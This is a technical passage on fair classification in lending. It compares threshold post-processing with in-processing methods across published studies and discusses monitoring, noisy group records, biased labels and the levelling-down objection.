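$$\sum_v P(\hat\eta = v)\;\Big|\,E\big[(\hat\eta-\eta)\,c(x) \,\big|\, \hat\eta = v\big]\Big| \;\le\; \kappa,$$

where the sum runs over all the values $v$ that the score can take.

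Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, worked out which sets the list must contain. The lender first names a class of rival classifiers to match, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. The list must contain each group, the set of people that each rival approves, and the overlap of each such set with each group. If the groups overlap, as sex and race do, it must also contain the sets that the shifted thresholds pick out. Multicalibration on the groups already covers these sets when the groups are separate.

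If a score passes, post-processing it matches the best rival that meets the fairness limit. Suppose a rival met the limit and made fewer mistakes than the shifted cutoffs. Since the score is right on average among the people the rival approves, it gives nearly the correct error and false positive rates for that rival. The rival would then also beat the cutoffs when judged by the score, which is impossible because the cutoffs are the best possible rule by that measure. This result is weaker than matching the fair Bayes classifier, but it requires much less. A lender can achieve it with a realistic amount of data if the class of rivals isn't too rich, and the same score then works for every tolerance and several fairness criteria.

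The proven guarantee is loose here as well. The post-processed rule's error exceeds that of the best fair rival by at most $5\kappa + 4\sqrt\kappa$. This bound is 45 percentage points with $\kappa = 0.01$ and still 4 with $\kappa = 0.0001$. The theorem's fairness limit applies to each group's gap in false positive rates multiplied by the share of the population that belongs to the group and has the label 0. For a group where that share is 2%, a limit of 0.01 permits a gap of 50 percentage points. In their experiment, Globus-Harris and colleagues used ordinary gradient-boosted trees with no guarantee of multicalibration, and post-processing still reached the fairness limit.

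Checking calibration also takes a lot of data. Scores close to the cutoff matter most, because a small bias there changes decisions. In group 0, one applicant in eight has a score within 0.05 of the cutoff of 0.38, so a labelled sample of 2,000 contains about 100 of them. Their repayment rate is uncertain by nearly 10 percentage points either way. To measure it to within 5 points, the lender needs about 7,000 labelled records.

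## Comparing the method with others on benchmark data

Shifting thresholds gives the best fair rule when the scores are the true probabilities. With a worse model, a lender might do better to build the fairness limit into training. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a problem where training with the limit outperforms shifting thresholds by almost the largest possible margin.

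### A case that correction can't repair

In lending terms, half of all applicants repay. Of those who repay, 95% belong to group 1, and of those who default, 95% belong to group 0. The lender also knows who has a steady job. Of those who repay, 90% have one, and of those who default, 10% do. Among people with the same outcome, having a steady job is unrelated to group. The lender wants to satisfy equalized odds exactly.

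An applicant's group predicts repayment slightly better than their job does, so the Bayes classifier approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, and is wrong 5% of the time. If the lender tries to correct these yes-or-no decisions without using any other data, it can equalize the error rates only by ignoring them, because they contain no information except the group. The corrected rule is then wrong half the time. Lending to everyone with a steady job satisfies equalized odds exactly and is wrong only 10% of the time. In the general version, the group predicts repayment wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ and the job with probability $2\varepsilon$. The corrected rule's error is always 1/2, while the best fair error is at most $2\varepsilon$.

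The lender could have avoided this by keeping the scores:

| | Steady job | No steady job |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.994 | 0.679 |
| Group 0 | 0.321 | 0.006 |

With cutoffs of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0, threshold shifting approves loans for exactly the people with steady jobs. It therefore finds the best fair rule here, and the problem came from rounding the scores to yes or no. A model trained with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has the same weakness, because the best output under that loss is also only a yes or no.

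A second construction in the same paper is harder to dismiss, because the model does produce scores. Suppose the lender may use only one variable. It picks the group, and the model gives 0.95 to everyone in group 1 and 0.05 to everyone in group 0. These scores are perfectly calibrated within each group, but no cutoff can recover what the job would have told the lender. The corrected predictor has a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a model that uses the job instead. A cap on the total size of a linear model's weights, a common safeguard against overfitting, does similar but milder harm. When the group misleads 10% of the time and the job 20%, the errors are 0.25 and 0.18. (The printed bound for this case has a plus sign where the calculation gives a minus, which makes the gap look much smaller.)

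Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be imposed during training, but their own procedure still ends with post-processing. It trains a model under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then corrects the model on the other half. They also proved that the training problem is computationally hard, and had to replace equalized odds with a weaker condition to make it tractable. They accept that post-processing works when the model is unrestricted and its scores are nearly the best possible under squared error. Experiments are needed to show how often real models come that close.

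### Undoing a model's fairness training

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared methods for achieving equalized odds. They found two faults in earlier comparisons, which had often favoured newer methods over post-processing. Researchers usually required exact parity from the post-processed classifier but allowed the other methods some disparity, which is easier to achieve. The methods also started from different underlying models, so a new method could perform better just because its model was more accurate.

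They addressed the first fault with a linear program that corrects a classifier to any chosen tolerance. They addressed the second with "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness, keeps its scores, and chooses the most accurate cutoff for each group with no fairness limit. Suppose an ordinary model A is 81% accurate with a disparity of 0.30, and a fairness-trained model B is 78% accurate with a disparity of 0.05, so neither is better on both measures. If B is only 80% accurate after unprocessing, A has the better scores, and A corrected to a disparity of 0.05 will probably be more accurate than the original B.

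The study compared 20 methods. Four were ordinary models: gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these models with five fairness methods, two that alter the data before training and three that change the training itself. Ten of the 11 tasks came from five datasets in the 2018 American Community Survey, each covering between 0.6 and 2.3 million people and used once with four racial groups and once with two. The eleventh used a medical survey of 49,075 people. Cruz and Hardt trained each method with 50 random settings on every task, for a total of 11,000 models and over 20,000 hours of processor time.

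For each task, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without looking at its fairness. They then shifted its thresholds to meet a range of disparity tolerances and measured the results on fresh data. On all 11 tasks, the chosen model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within the 95% confidence intervals.

The best model on each of the five main tasks was a set of gradient-boosted trees, but on three of the tasks it came from a fairness method rather than ordinary training. Some fairness methods use at least ten times as much computation as ordinary training, which may be why they sometimes produce better scores. A lender can keep those scores and choose its own thresholds by solving a linear program, which usually takes a few seconds.

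The choice of model mattered a great deal. On the two tasks the paper presents in most detail, logistic regression never came near the best results, with or without a fairness method. A lender that insists on a simple scorecard may therefore lose more accuracy from the scorecard than from the fairness limit. Such a scorecard is also closer to the restricted model in the counterexample.

A finding that the method matched others is weak where the confidence intervals are wide, as they were on the medical survey. With two racial groups, there was also almost nothing to compare on two of the five census tasks, because the best models had a disparity below 0.01 before any correction. The corrected classifier uses each person's group, so the finding is of little use to a lender that isn't allowed to use that information.

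### A simulation with a known optimum

On real data nobody knows the best possible accuracy, so a method can beat all its rivals and still be far from the optimum. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested their plug-in rule on artificial data for which they could calculate it. They trained on 10,000 people and tested on 5,000:

| Criterion | Tolerance | Best possible accuracy | Plug-in accuracy | Measured disparity |
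|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0.727 | 0.722 | 0.013 |
| | 0.10 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.100 |
| | 0.20 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.200 |
| Equality of opportunity | 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.017 |
| | 0.10 | 0.745 | 0.744 | 0.101 |
| Predictive equality | 0 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.020 |
| | 0.10 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.099 |

The only gap larger than 0.001 is in the top row, and it may come from a misprint. The lowest error is convex in the tolerance, so each equal cut in the tolerance should lose at least as much accuracy as the one before. But the best accuracy falls by 0.010 when the tolerance goes from 0.20 to 0.10, and by only 0.009 when it goes from 0.10 to exact parity. A best accuracy of 0.722 in the top row would fit the rest of the column and match the plug-in rule. The description of the data also contains a mistake, since the four shares of people by group and label add up to 1.09.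 They would add up to 1 if the share for group 1 with label 0 were 0.21 instead of 0.30.

Much of the measured disparity of 0.013 could also be due to chance, since even an exactly fair rule would show an average gap of about 0.01 in a test sample of 5,000.

The simulation was an easy test, however, because the features follow normal distributions with the same spread for every group and label, so logistic regression has exactly the right form for the scores. It shows that the search for the multiplier works when the model is right, but can't show how much accuracy the rule loses otherwise.

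Two other methods in the same paper, one that resamples the training data and one that changes how heavily mistakes are penalized during training, were within 0.001 of the plug-in rule throughout. The stage at which the correction happens makes little difference when the model is right.

### Adult, COMPAS and law school

Zeng and colleagues then applied the three methods to real data under demographic parity. They used a small neural network and 50 random splits of each dataset. On Adult they compared men with women. On COMPAS and on a set of law-school admissions data, they compared white with non-white people. The plug-in rule came close to its target on average:

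| Dataset | Disparity at target 0 | At a middle target | At the loosest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.006 | 0.082 (target 0.08) | 0.158 (target 0.16) |
| COMPAS | 0.030 | 0.116 (target 0.12) | 0.233 (target 0.24) |
| Law school | 0.004 | 0.032 (target 0.032) | 0.063 (target 0.064) |

The last target appears in the paper as 0.64, evidently a slipped decimal point.

On COMPAS, which covers only a few thousand defendants, the disparity varied widely around its average from split to split. With a target of 0.06, the standard deviation was 0.034, so about one split in six probably gave a disparity of 0.10 or more. On the law-school data, the standard deviation was only about 0.005.

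The plug-in rule was about as accurate as two other post-processing methods, one based on the bias score and one that uses optimal transport to map both groups' scores to a common distribution. This is expected in theory, because all three estimate the same optimal rule. Adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the group from the classifier's output, never got close to exact parity. Another in-processing method, which adds a smoothed version of the disparity to the training penalty, lost accuracy abruptly as the disparity approached zero.

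For FairBayes-DDP+, the version designed to handle tied scores, Zeng and colleagues give exact figures on Adult:

| Method | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| FairBayes-DDP+, tolerance 0 | 0.791 | 0.008 |
| FairBayes-DDP+, tolerance 0.04 | 0.797 | 0.033 |
| FairBayes-DDP+, tolerance 0.06 | 0.800 | 0.054 |
| FairBayes-DDP+, tolerance 0.10 | 0.805 | 0.096 |
| Optimal transport, tolerance 0 | 0.790 | 0.008 |
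| Bias score, tolerance 0 | 0.790 | 0.007 |
| Adversarial training | 0.799 | 0.055 |
| Smoothed penalty | 0.784 | 0.039 |

Adversarial training reaches an accuracy of 0.799 with a disparity of 0.055, and FairBayes-DDP+ reaches 0.800 at nearly the same disparity. Adversarial training looks better only if its accuracy is compared with the 0.791 that FairBayes-DDP+ reaches at a different disparity, and such a comparison has the first fault that Cruz and Hardt described. The smoothed penalty has lower accuracy and higher disparity than FairBayes-DDP+ with a tolerance of 0.04.

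Tightening the tolerance from 0.10 to zero lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. As expected from the theory, the loss accelerates, with each reduction of 0.02 lowering accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points at the loose end of the range and by 0.3 points at the tight end.

The differences between the post-processing methods are too small to distinguish from sampling noise. If two rules disagree about 2% of the roughly 16,000 people in Adult's usual test set, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.001. The model is also weak. FairBayes-DDP+ used only age, years of education and weekly working hours, because its theory suits a few continuous features. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn \$50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone is right about 76% of the time and is perfectly fair by this criterion. At exact parity, the method is only three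 percentage points more accurate than this baseline.

### Choosing the error rates first

A lender may want approval rates, error rates and positive predictive values to all be similar across groups. Shifting thresholds can't always achieve this. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) start from the error rates instead of the thresholds.

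Once the lender knows what share of a group would repay, the true and false positive rates determine all the other rates. If 60% of a group would repay, and the lender approves 80% of those who would and 30% of those who wouldn't, it approves $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 60\%$ of the group, and 80% of its loans go to people who repay. So the method first finds the pairs of true and false positive rates that each group's scores can achieve, then picks the most accurate combination that meets every limit.

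Since predictive parity isn't linear in the lender's decisions, Jiang and Dobriban fix a central positive predictive value, say 0.75, and require each group's value to differ from it by at most half the tolerance. Multiplying each group's condition by its approval rate makes it linear, so the problem becomes a linear program. They solve it for many central values and keep the best result.

The chosen rates may be worse for some groups than those a threshold would give. To reach them, the method starts from group thresholds and replaces some decisions with a weighted coin toss. It picks the starting thresholds to change as few decisions as possible, which is about 6% on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome, the income task from the American Community Survey.

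The test demanded demographic parity, equality of opportunity, predictive equality and predictive parity together, each with a tolerance of 0.05. For comparison, Jiang and Dobriban ran Xian and Zhao's LinearPost, which enforces one criterion and doesn't cover predictive parity. The gaps in this table are in positive predictive value:

| | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap | ACSIncome accuracy | ACSIncome gap |
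|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| LinearPost, demographic parity | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| LinearPost, equalized odds | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Error rates chosen directly | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

Compared with LinearPost, choosing the rates directly narrows the gap by 7 or 8 percentage points on COMPAS and by 26 to 28 points on ACSIncome, but lowers accuracy by 6 and 9 points. Its gap of 0.07 is above the tolerance, although the paper counts it as a success because the difference is within two standard deviations. Both LinearPost corrections widened the gap in predictive value compared with no correction, so a lender that shifts its thresholds for one criterion should check the others.

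Most of the lost accuracy comes from the four limits. Even a rule chosen using the test labels reached an accuracy of only 0.62 on COMPAS and 0.69 on ACSIncome. On COMPAS, predicting that nobody will reoffend is right about 55% of the time, so meeting all four limits removes about half of the classifier's advantage over that guess. The gap in false omission rates, which none of the limits covered, grew from 0.03 to 0.15 on COMPAS and from 0.08 to 0.23 on ACSIncome.

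A second experiment on ACSIncome also limited that gap, along with the gaps in true positive rates and predictive values, to 0.10 each. Accuracy fell to about 0.57, and the gap in selection rates grew to about 48 percentage points, so few people would call the resulting rule fair even though it meets three definitions of fairness.

### Training scores for later shifting

In-processing methods fix the tolerance during training, so a lender that later wants a different tolerance has to retrain the model. Sakata and Fukuchi's *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) presents a method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, that changes the training but lets the user choose the tolerance afterwards. It trains a network to produce features suited to shifting the threshold later under demographic parity.

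This training method adds a penalty for the distance between people's features and the boundary of the exact-parity classifier, because loosening the tolerance a little recovers a lot of accuracy when many people are close to that boundary. The boundary moves as the network learns, so training has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. After training, the lender searches for the multiplier as usual and can change the tolerance at any time. An earlier approach feeds the tolerance into the network as an extra input, but that network may need to be about twice as wide to match separately trained ones.

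Sakata and Fukuchi found that, on real data, their method consistently gave a better trade-off than ordinary threshold shifting. It was comparable to in-processing methods and sometimes better. The improvement must come from imperfections in the ordinary scores, because no new set of features can do better than shifting thresholds on the true probabilities.

They motivate the method with the 2017 counterexample, which they read as proof that post-processing can't reach the best accuracy under equalized odds and probably not under other criteria either. This reading goes too far, because the counterexample works only if the model is restricted or its scores are rounded to yes or no. Their result is also compatible with the large comparison of 11,000 models. There too, some of the best scores came from fairness methods, and the decisions were then adjusted by shifting thresholds. A lender could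 unprocess the new network and see whether its scores predict better than those of well-tuned boosted trees. But the lender has to train the network itself, so the method can't help with a model bought from someone else.

### Estimating the best possible trade-off

A lender can't tell from comparisons between methods how much room for improvement is left. Sharma and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error at each tolerance without training a classifier. They need only each person's group and "soft label" (the probability that the person's label is 1), not the person's features.

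The method splits the list at random into two parts. It estimates the group shares and computes the cutoffs for a given multiplier on the first part, then applies those cutoffs to the second part to calculate the total expected mistakes and the disparity. Bisection finds the multiplier for each tolerance, and repeating this for many tolerances traces the whole curve.

For the example lender with uniform scores, the lowest error any method can achieve at a tolerance of 0.05 is 29.5%. If the lender's trained classifier has a disparity of 0.05 and an error of 32%, then 2.5 percentage points of that error are avoidable. If the error is already down to 29.6%, the lender can collect more informative features instead of looking for a better algorithm.

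In experiments on artificial and real data, the estimated curve was below those of all but one competing method. Sharma and colleagues explain that that method estimates a different lower bound on the trade-off. On the Adult dataset, they took the soft labels from a logistic regression, and the curve was still below those of the other methods.

The weak point is where the soft labels come from. If ten doctors read the same scan and seven see a tumour, 0.7 is a natural soft label, although it measures the doctors' disagreement and may not be the true probability. A loan has only one outcome, so a lender has to use a model's scores, and errors in those scores shift the estimated limit:

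- An overconfident model makes the limit too low. If it gives everyone a score of 0.9 or 0.1, the estimated lowest error without a fairness limit is 10%, whatever the truth.
- A calibrated but crude model makes it too high. With the earlier scores of 0.6 for all of group 1 and 0.4 for all of group 0, the estimate is 40%, although the true minimum is 28.75%.

In the second case, the lender might conclude that its classifier is as good as possible, even though a better model would remove more than a quarter of its mistakes.

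### Old data and small samples

The popular datasets are poor substitutes for a lender's records. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because other researchers had found measurement biases and features that reveal the label. They also left out German Credit, which has only 1,000 people, dates from 1973–1975 and records sex in a way that nobody can reliably decode. Adult comes from the 1994 census, and its label is an income bracket, which no institution needs to predict to make a decision about someone.

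A small test set also can't distinguish good methods from each other. If 200 people in each group have the label 1 and the true positive rates are around 70%, the standard error of the gap between those rates is between 4 and 5 percentage points. Two methods whose true gaps are 2 and 5 points could easily rank in the opposite order on another random split.

Larger surveys solve the problem of size, but they contain the label for everyone, whereas a lender learns the outcome only for the people it approved. The usual random split also draws the test cases from the same population and period as the training data, while a lender's next applicants may apply under different economic conditions. The datasets are all tables with a modest number of columns, on which boosted trees do very well. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where a model's scores may be much further from the true probabilities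 and the advantage of correcting a model after training is less certain.

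## Checking the rule in use

The example lender's cutoffs, 0.38 for group 0 and 0.58 for group 1, equalise approval rates only for applicants like the ones used to set them. Suppose a competitor attracts group 0's best applicants, leaving that group's scores spread uniformly from 0 to 0.7. The lender now approves 0.32/0.7 = 45.7% of group 0 but still 52.5% of group 1, a gap of 6.8 percentage points. Each person's score is still correct, so the lender only has to find the multiplier again. The multiplier rises from 0.096 to 0.12, which moves the cutoffs to 0.35 for group 0 and 0.60 for group 1, and the lender approves half of each group.

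If only the group shares change, demographic parity still holds, because each group's approval rate depends on its own scores and its own cutoff. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) uses this as a definition, under which a rule satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall approval rate stays the same whatever the mix of groups among applicants. The best cutoffs do change, however. With group shares of 0.8 and 0.2, they are 0.54 and 0.34, and a lender that keeps the old cutoffs makes 20 avoidable mistakes per 10,000 decisions.

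### When repayment rates change

Suppose a recession lowers group 0's repayment rate from 40% to 30%, but good borrowers still look like earlier good borrowers and bad ones like earlier bad ones. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that equalized odds and equality of opportunity then still hold for the new applicants, because the lender approves the same share of good borrowers as before and the same share of bad ones.

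Demographic parity does depend on those proportions, because the lender approves a larger share of good borrowers than of bad ones. At the cutoff of 0.38, group 0's true and false positive rates are 77.4% and 35.9%, so a ten-point fall in its repayment rate lowers its approval rate from 52.5% to about 48%. If group 1's repayment rate also fell by ten points, the two approval rates would fall together and stay equal. Asiaee and Aryan proved that a useful classifier can keep parity through such a change only if the groups' changes offset each other in this way.

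In the recession, a lender using equality of opportunity still approves good borrowers at the same rate in both groups, but its rule is no longer the most accurate one, because an applicant at group 0's old cutoff of 0.417 now has only a 31% chance of repaying. Other changes do break parity. When the competitor takes group 0's best applicants, the equality-of-opportunity cutoffs approve 64.5% of the good borrowers in group 0, compared with 72.8% in group 1.

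Asiaee and Aryan simulated a population in which two groups' rates of positive labels changed from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. Without adaptation, the original model produced a gap in selection rates of 0.106. Choosing new cutoffs on unlabelled data from the new population reduced the gap to 0.023, and their full method, which also corrects each score for the new rates, reduced it to 0.020. For demographic parity, then, nearly all of the improvement came from the new cutoffs. On Adult data resampled to imitate a shift, the full method reduced the gap from 0.189 to 0.013, but accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%.

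Real populations differ in more than their label rates. Taturyan and colleagues fitted several methods to 80,000 Californians from the 2018 American Community Survey and tested them in 11 other states. The table shows the average gaps in those states, with the tolerance set at 0.01:

| | Selection rates | True positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.122 | 0.081 |
| Post-processing | 0.040 | 0.057 |
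| Training for stability | 0.052 | 0.022 |

Post-processing still removed two thirds of the gap in selection rates but less than a third of the gap in true positive rates, and both gaps stayed well above the tolerance. The last row is the paper's own method, which trains a rule to behave the same way under different mixes of groups. A lender expanding into a new region should calibrate its cutoffs there instead of reusing its existing ones.

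### What to watch and when to refit

A lender should monitor approval rates by group first, because they are available immediately. Repayment rates by group and score band come later and cover only approved applicants, but they are the only sign that the scores have become inaccurate. The lender should also track each group's share of applicants, because a change in shares makes the cutoffs inefficient without creating a gap in approval rates.

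Sampling error limits how quickly a lender can react. With 1,000 applicants a month, the standard error of the measured gap is about 3 points, so a true gap of 6.8 points is barely distinguishable from noise in a single month. Refitting every month would be worse than waiting, because each new pair of cutoffs would have its own error of about the same size.

A cumulative monitor uses the data better than a series of separate tests. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested one that adds up how far each reading of the gap exceeds 0.11 and alerts when the total passes 0.1. Three readings of 0.15 would trigger it. Of 21 corrected models, the monitor flagged nine almost immediately, because the correction had never brought their gap below 0.1. It flagged five more after seven or eight steps of simulated drift. The other seven drifted too little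 to trigger it, including one whose gap reached about 0.13. Narla chose the size of each drift, so the test shows how the monitor behaves but not how often real models drift.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) studied real drift using data on 1.7 million operations on American veterans. It trained models on data from 2013 and followed them until 2023. The models predicted deaths, readmissions and pneumonia after surgery, with a single cutoff for all patients. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both black and white patients, but its accuracy fell more for black patients. Updating the model helped both groups but did not close the new gap. In other cases, an update closed a gap or widened one.

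A lender has to recalibrate its cutoffs whenever it updates the model, even if the update improves overall accuracy. If the model hasn't changed, the lender can wait to recalibrate until the gap between groups, measured over several months, exceeds the tolerance by more than sampling error explains. It needs only a new multiplier if repayment rates still match the scores; otherwise it has to fix the scores first.

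### Wrong group records

All this monitoring relies on knowing who belongs to which group. Random errors in the records make a gap look smaller than it is. Let $\alpha$ be the share of people recorded in group 1 who really belong to group 0, and $\beta$ the share recorded in group 0 who really belong to group 1. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, showed that

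$$\text{recorded gap} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true gap},$$

because each recorded group's approval rate is a mixture of the two true rates. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, a true gap of 25 points looks like 20, and a lender that wants a true gap of at most 0.05 has to aim for 0.04. The formula assumes a rule that doesn't use the group to make decisions.

The same errors do more harm with group thresholds, because a person recorded in the wrong group also faces the wrong cutoff. Suppose the records put a random tenth of each group in the other group. The example lender measures a starting gap of 20 points and closes it with cutoffs of 0.566 and 0.409. The gap in its records is then zero, but the true gap is still 9 points. If the errors affect only the calibration sample, and the lender knows each new applicant's true group, the true gap is 5 points.

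In both cases the gap is much smaller than the original 25 points. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) proved more generally that a correction for equalized odds can't make the gaps larger when only the calibration records are wrong and two conditions hold. The errors must be unrelated to the original predictions among people with the same group and label, and the two groups' error rates must add up to no more than one. If either condition fails, the corrected classifier can be less fair than the original.

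Errors in group labels inferred from addresses often fail the first condition. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and the poor one has 30 from group a and 70 from group b. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b. An analyst who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group finds rates of 100% and 0%. The gap then appears to be 100 points instead of 40, and a lender that closed the apparent gap would overcorrect.

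A better estimate counts each person in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b. Here it gives exactly 40 points, because approval depends only on the neighbourhood. On real mortgage data, where approval can also differ by race within a neighbourhood, this estimate tended to be too low, while the estimate from the majority-group method tended to be too high.

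Official records of race and ethnicity are more reliable for some groups than for others. In *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System*, the records of serving and retired personnel matched the self-descriptions of 93% of those who described themselves as white and 90% of those who described themselves as black, but only 62% of American Indians and Alaska Natives. The records had no race or ethnicity for about 63% of dependants. A lender can ask a sample of its applicants which group they belong to, estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each group, and see whether the errors are small enough to ignore.

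### Smaller groups inside the larger ones

Suppose group 0 is half rural and half urban, with rural scores running from 0 to 0.4 and urban scores from 0.4 to 0.8. At the cutoff of 0.38, the lender approves 52.5% of group 0, the same rate as for group 1. But it approves everyone in the urban half and only 5% of the rural half. Of the sixty loans that group 0 gained from the correction, fifty went to urban applicants, because the applicants with scores just below 0.5 were urban.

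A correction that changes the decisions nearest the threshold will often favour the better-off part of a disadvantaged group. The lender can treat rural and urban applicants as separate groups, but smaller groups make the measured gaps noisier. One of Narla's test sets, from COMPAS, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With these groups included, the largest gap in one model's selection rates appeared to grow from 0.545 to 0.714 after the correction. Among groups with at least 30 people, it fell from 0.385 to 0.187.

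Random variation between training runs can also make the thresholds appear to cause harm. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, fitted equalized-odds thresholds to American census data and examined the cases where the gap between races or between sexes shrank by at least one percentage point and accuracy fell by no more than one point. In 61.7% of these cases, the gaps between combinations of race and sex widened or decisions became less accurate for the worst-off combination. Rerunning the uncorrected model with a different random seed produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. A lender should check the combinations, but it should also rerun its own model a few times before concluding that the thresholds caused what it finds.

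### When the recorded label is biased

The fair Bayes classifier makes the fewest mistakes in predicting the recorded label. If that label is wrong more often for one group, accuracy measured against it may fall without any loss of accuracy in predicting the true label.

Suppose the lender's collections staff wrongly record one in five of group 0's good borrowers as defaulters, at random. The model learns from these records, so each score in group 0 is four fifths of the true probability of repaying. With a cutoff of 0.5, the lender therefore refuses people in group 0 unless their true chance of repaying is at least 62.5%.

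Exact demographic parity appears to add 120 mistakes per 10,000 decisions, but judged by what borrowers really do, it removes 12. Raising group 1's cutoff to 0.58 adds 48 mistakes, while lowering group 0's to 0.38 removes 60, because the true probability at group 0's cutoff falls from 62.5% to 47.5%, which is much closer to one half. Equality of opportunity appears to add 52 mistakes but really removes 43. It also equalises the true approval rates among good borrowers, because staff pick from those borrowers at random, which leaves the approval rate among the rest unchanged.

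*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem of this kind by Blum and Stangl. Under some conditions, in a simple model of biased data, the fair Bayes classifier on the biased records is the same as the ordinary Bayes classifier for the unbiased population.

This argument is easy to abuse, since the records could instead be biased in group 0's favor. If they missed some of group 0's defaults, the correction would lose more accuracy than it appeared to. The lender can't distinguish the two cases using the scores and recorded labels alone, so it needs other evidence, such as an independent team's review of a random sample of files from each group. If the review finds the error, the lender should correct the labels and retrain. In the example, a cutoff of one half on the true probabilities would approve 62.5% of group 1 and 50% of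 group 0, so half of the original gap came from the records.

### Equal scores, unequal decisions

Some objections would remain even if every score, label and group record were right. Legal limits, the use of proxies and random decisions each raise problems, but the most basic objection is that the rule can treat two people differently when they have the same chance of repaying. With cutoffs of 0.58 and 0.38, an applicant with a score of 0.50 gets a loan in group 0 and a refusal in group 1. The decision would be reversed for 250 of every 1,000 applicants if they belonged to the other group.

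In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for applying a single threshold to the most accurate risk estimates available. They point out that unequal error rates don't show that a decision-maker held the groups to different standards. The example lender applies the same cutoff of one half to everyone, yet approves 78% of the good borrowers in group 1 and 61% in group 0. The rates differ because more of group 1's good borrowers have scores far above one half. To equalise the rates, the lender has to hold the two groups to different standards.

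The argument depends on the estimates being accurate. Given the collections staff's errors, a single cutoff on the recorded scores holds people to different standards, and it takes separate cutoffs of 0.50 and 0.40 to hold everyone to the same one. A lender with good evidence of such an error can accept Corbett-Davies and Goel's principle and still shift a threshold, but only by enough to correct the error.

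Someone who trusts the scores can reply that a loan does more than earn a return for the lender. If group 0 was shut out of credit for decades, another loan there may have a value to society that its chance of repayment doesn't capture. This is a reason to give approvals in group 0 a bonus, as the multiplier does, but not to aim for any particular gap between the groups. When the competitor took group 0's best applicants, exact parity required a multiplier of 0.12 instead of 0.096, although loans to group 0 had not become more valuable. A lender persuaded by this reply should choose the multiplier and accept whatever gap results. Setting the gap instead makes more sense for someone who thinks equal rates matter in themselves.

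The extent of unequal treatment depends on the criterion and the tolerance:

| | Decisions that depend on group, per 1,000 | Error, group 1 | Error, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 28.75% | 28.75% |
| Equality of opportunity, exact | 164 | 29.04% | 29.61% |
| Demographic parity, tolerance 0.05 | 200 | 29.26% | 29.90% |
| Demographic parity, exact | 250 | 29.55% | 30.55% |

A looser limit reduces the number of people affected. It doesn't answer someone who thinks that the group should never decide a single case.

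### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness measures reach parity by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-off group down to the level of the worst-off. They call this levelling down and argue that researchers rarely do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it.

In the table, every limit raises the error rate in both groups, and more so in group 0, the group it is meant to help. Judged by error rate, the lender is levelling down, making both groups worse off. But exact demographic parity also moves sixty loans from group 1 to group 0, so group 0 gains if we count loans instead. The right measure depends on what people want from the decision. Most loan applicants want the loan, so the number of loans matters to them. A patient wants a correct diagnosis, so equalising the rate of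 positive diagnoses at the expense of accuracy in both groups is hard to defend.

The objection applies most strongly to exact equalized odds, because it can require random mistakes in one group that don't help the other. Tomar's experiments suggest this happens in practice. Equalized-odds thresholds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points overall and by the same amount for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Part of that loss came about because the software maximized balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for the two labels. But balanced accuracy also fell, by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 for the worst-off combination.

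Narla found a similar problem behind a good fairness figure. A model for Lending Club loans predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but it did so by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter. The original model had predicted default for fewer than 4%, and only 20% of the loans went bad. Here too the software was maximising balanced accuracy, which tends to raise the number of predicted defaults even without a fairness limit. Anyone checking a corrected rule should therefore look at each group's rates before and after the correction, as well as the gap between groups.

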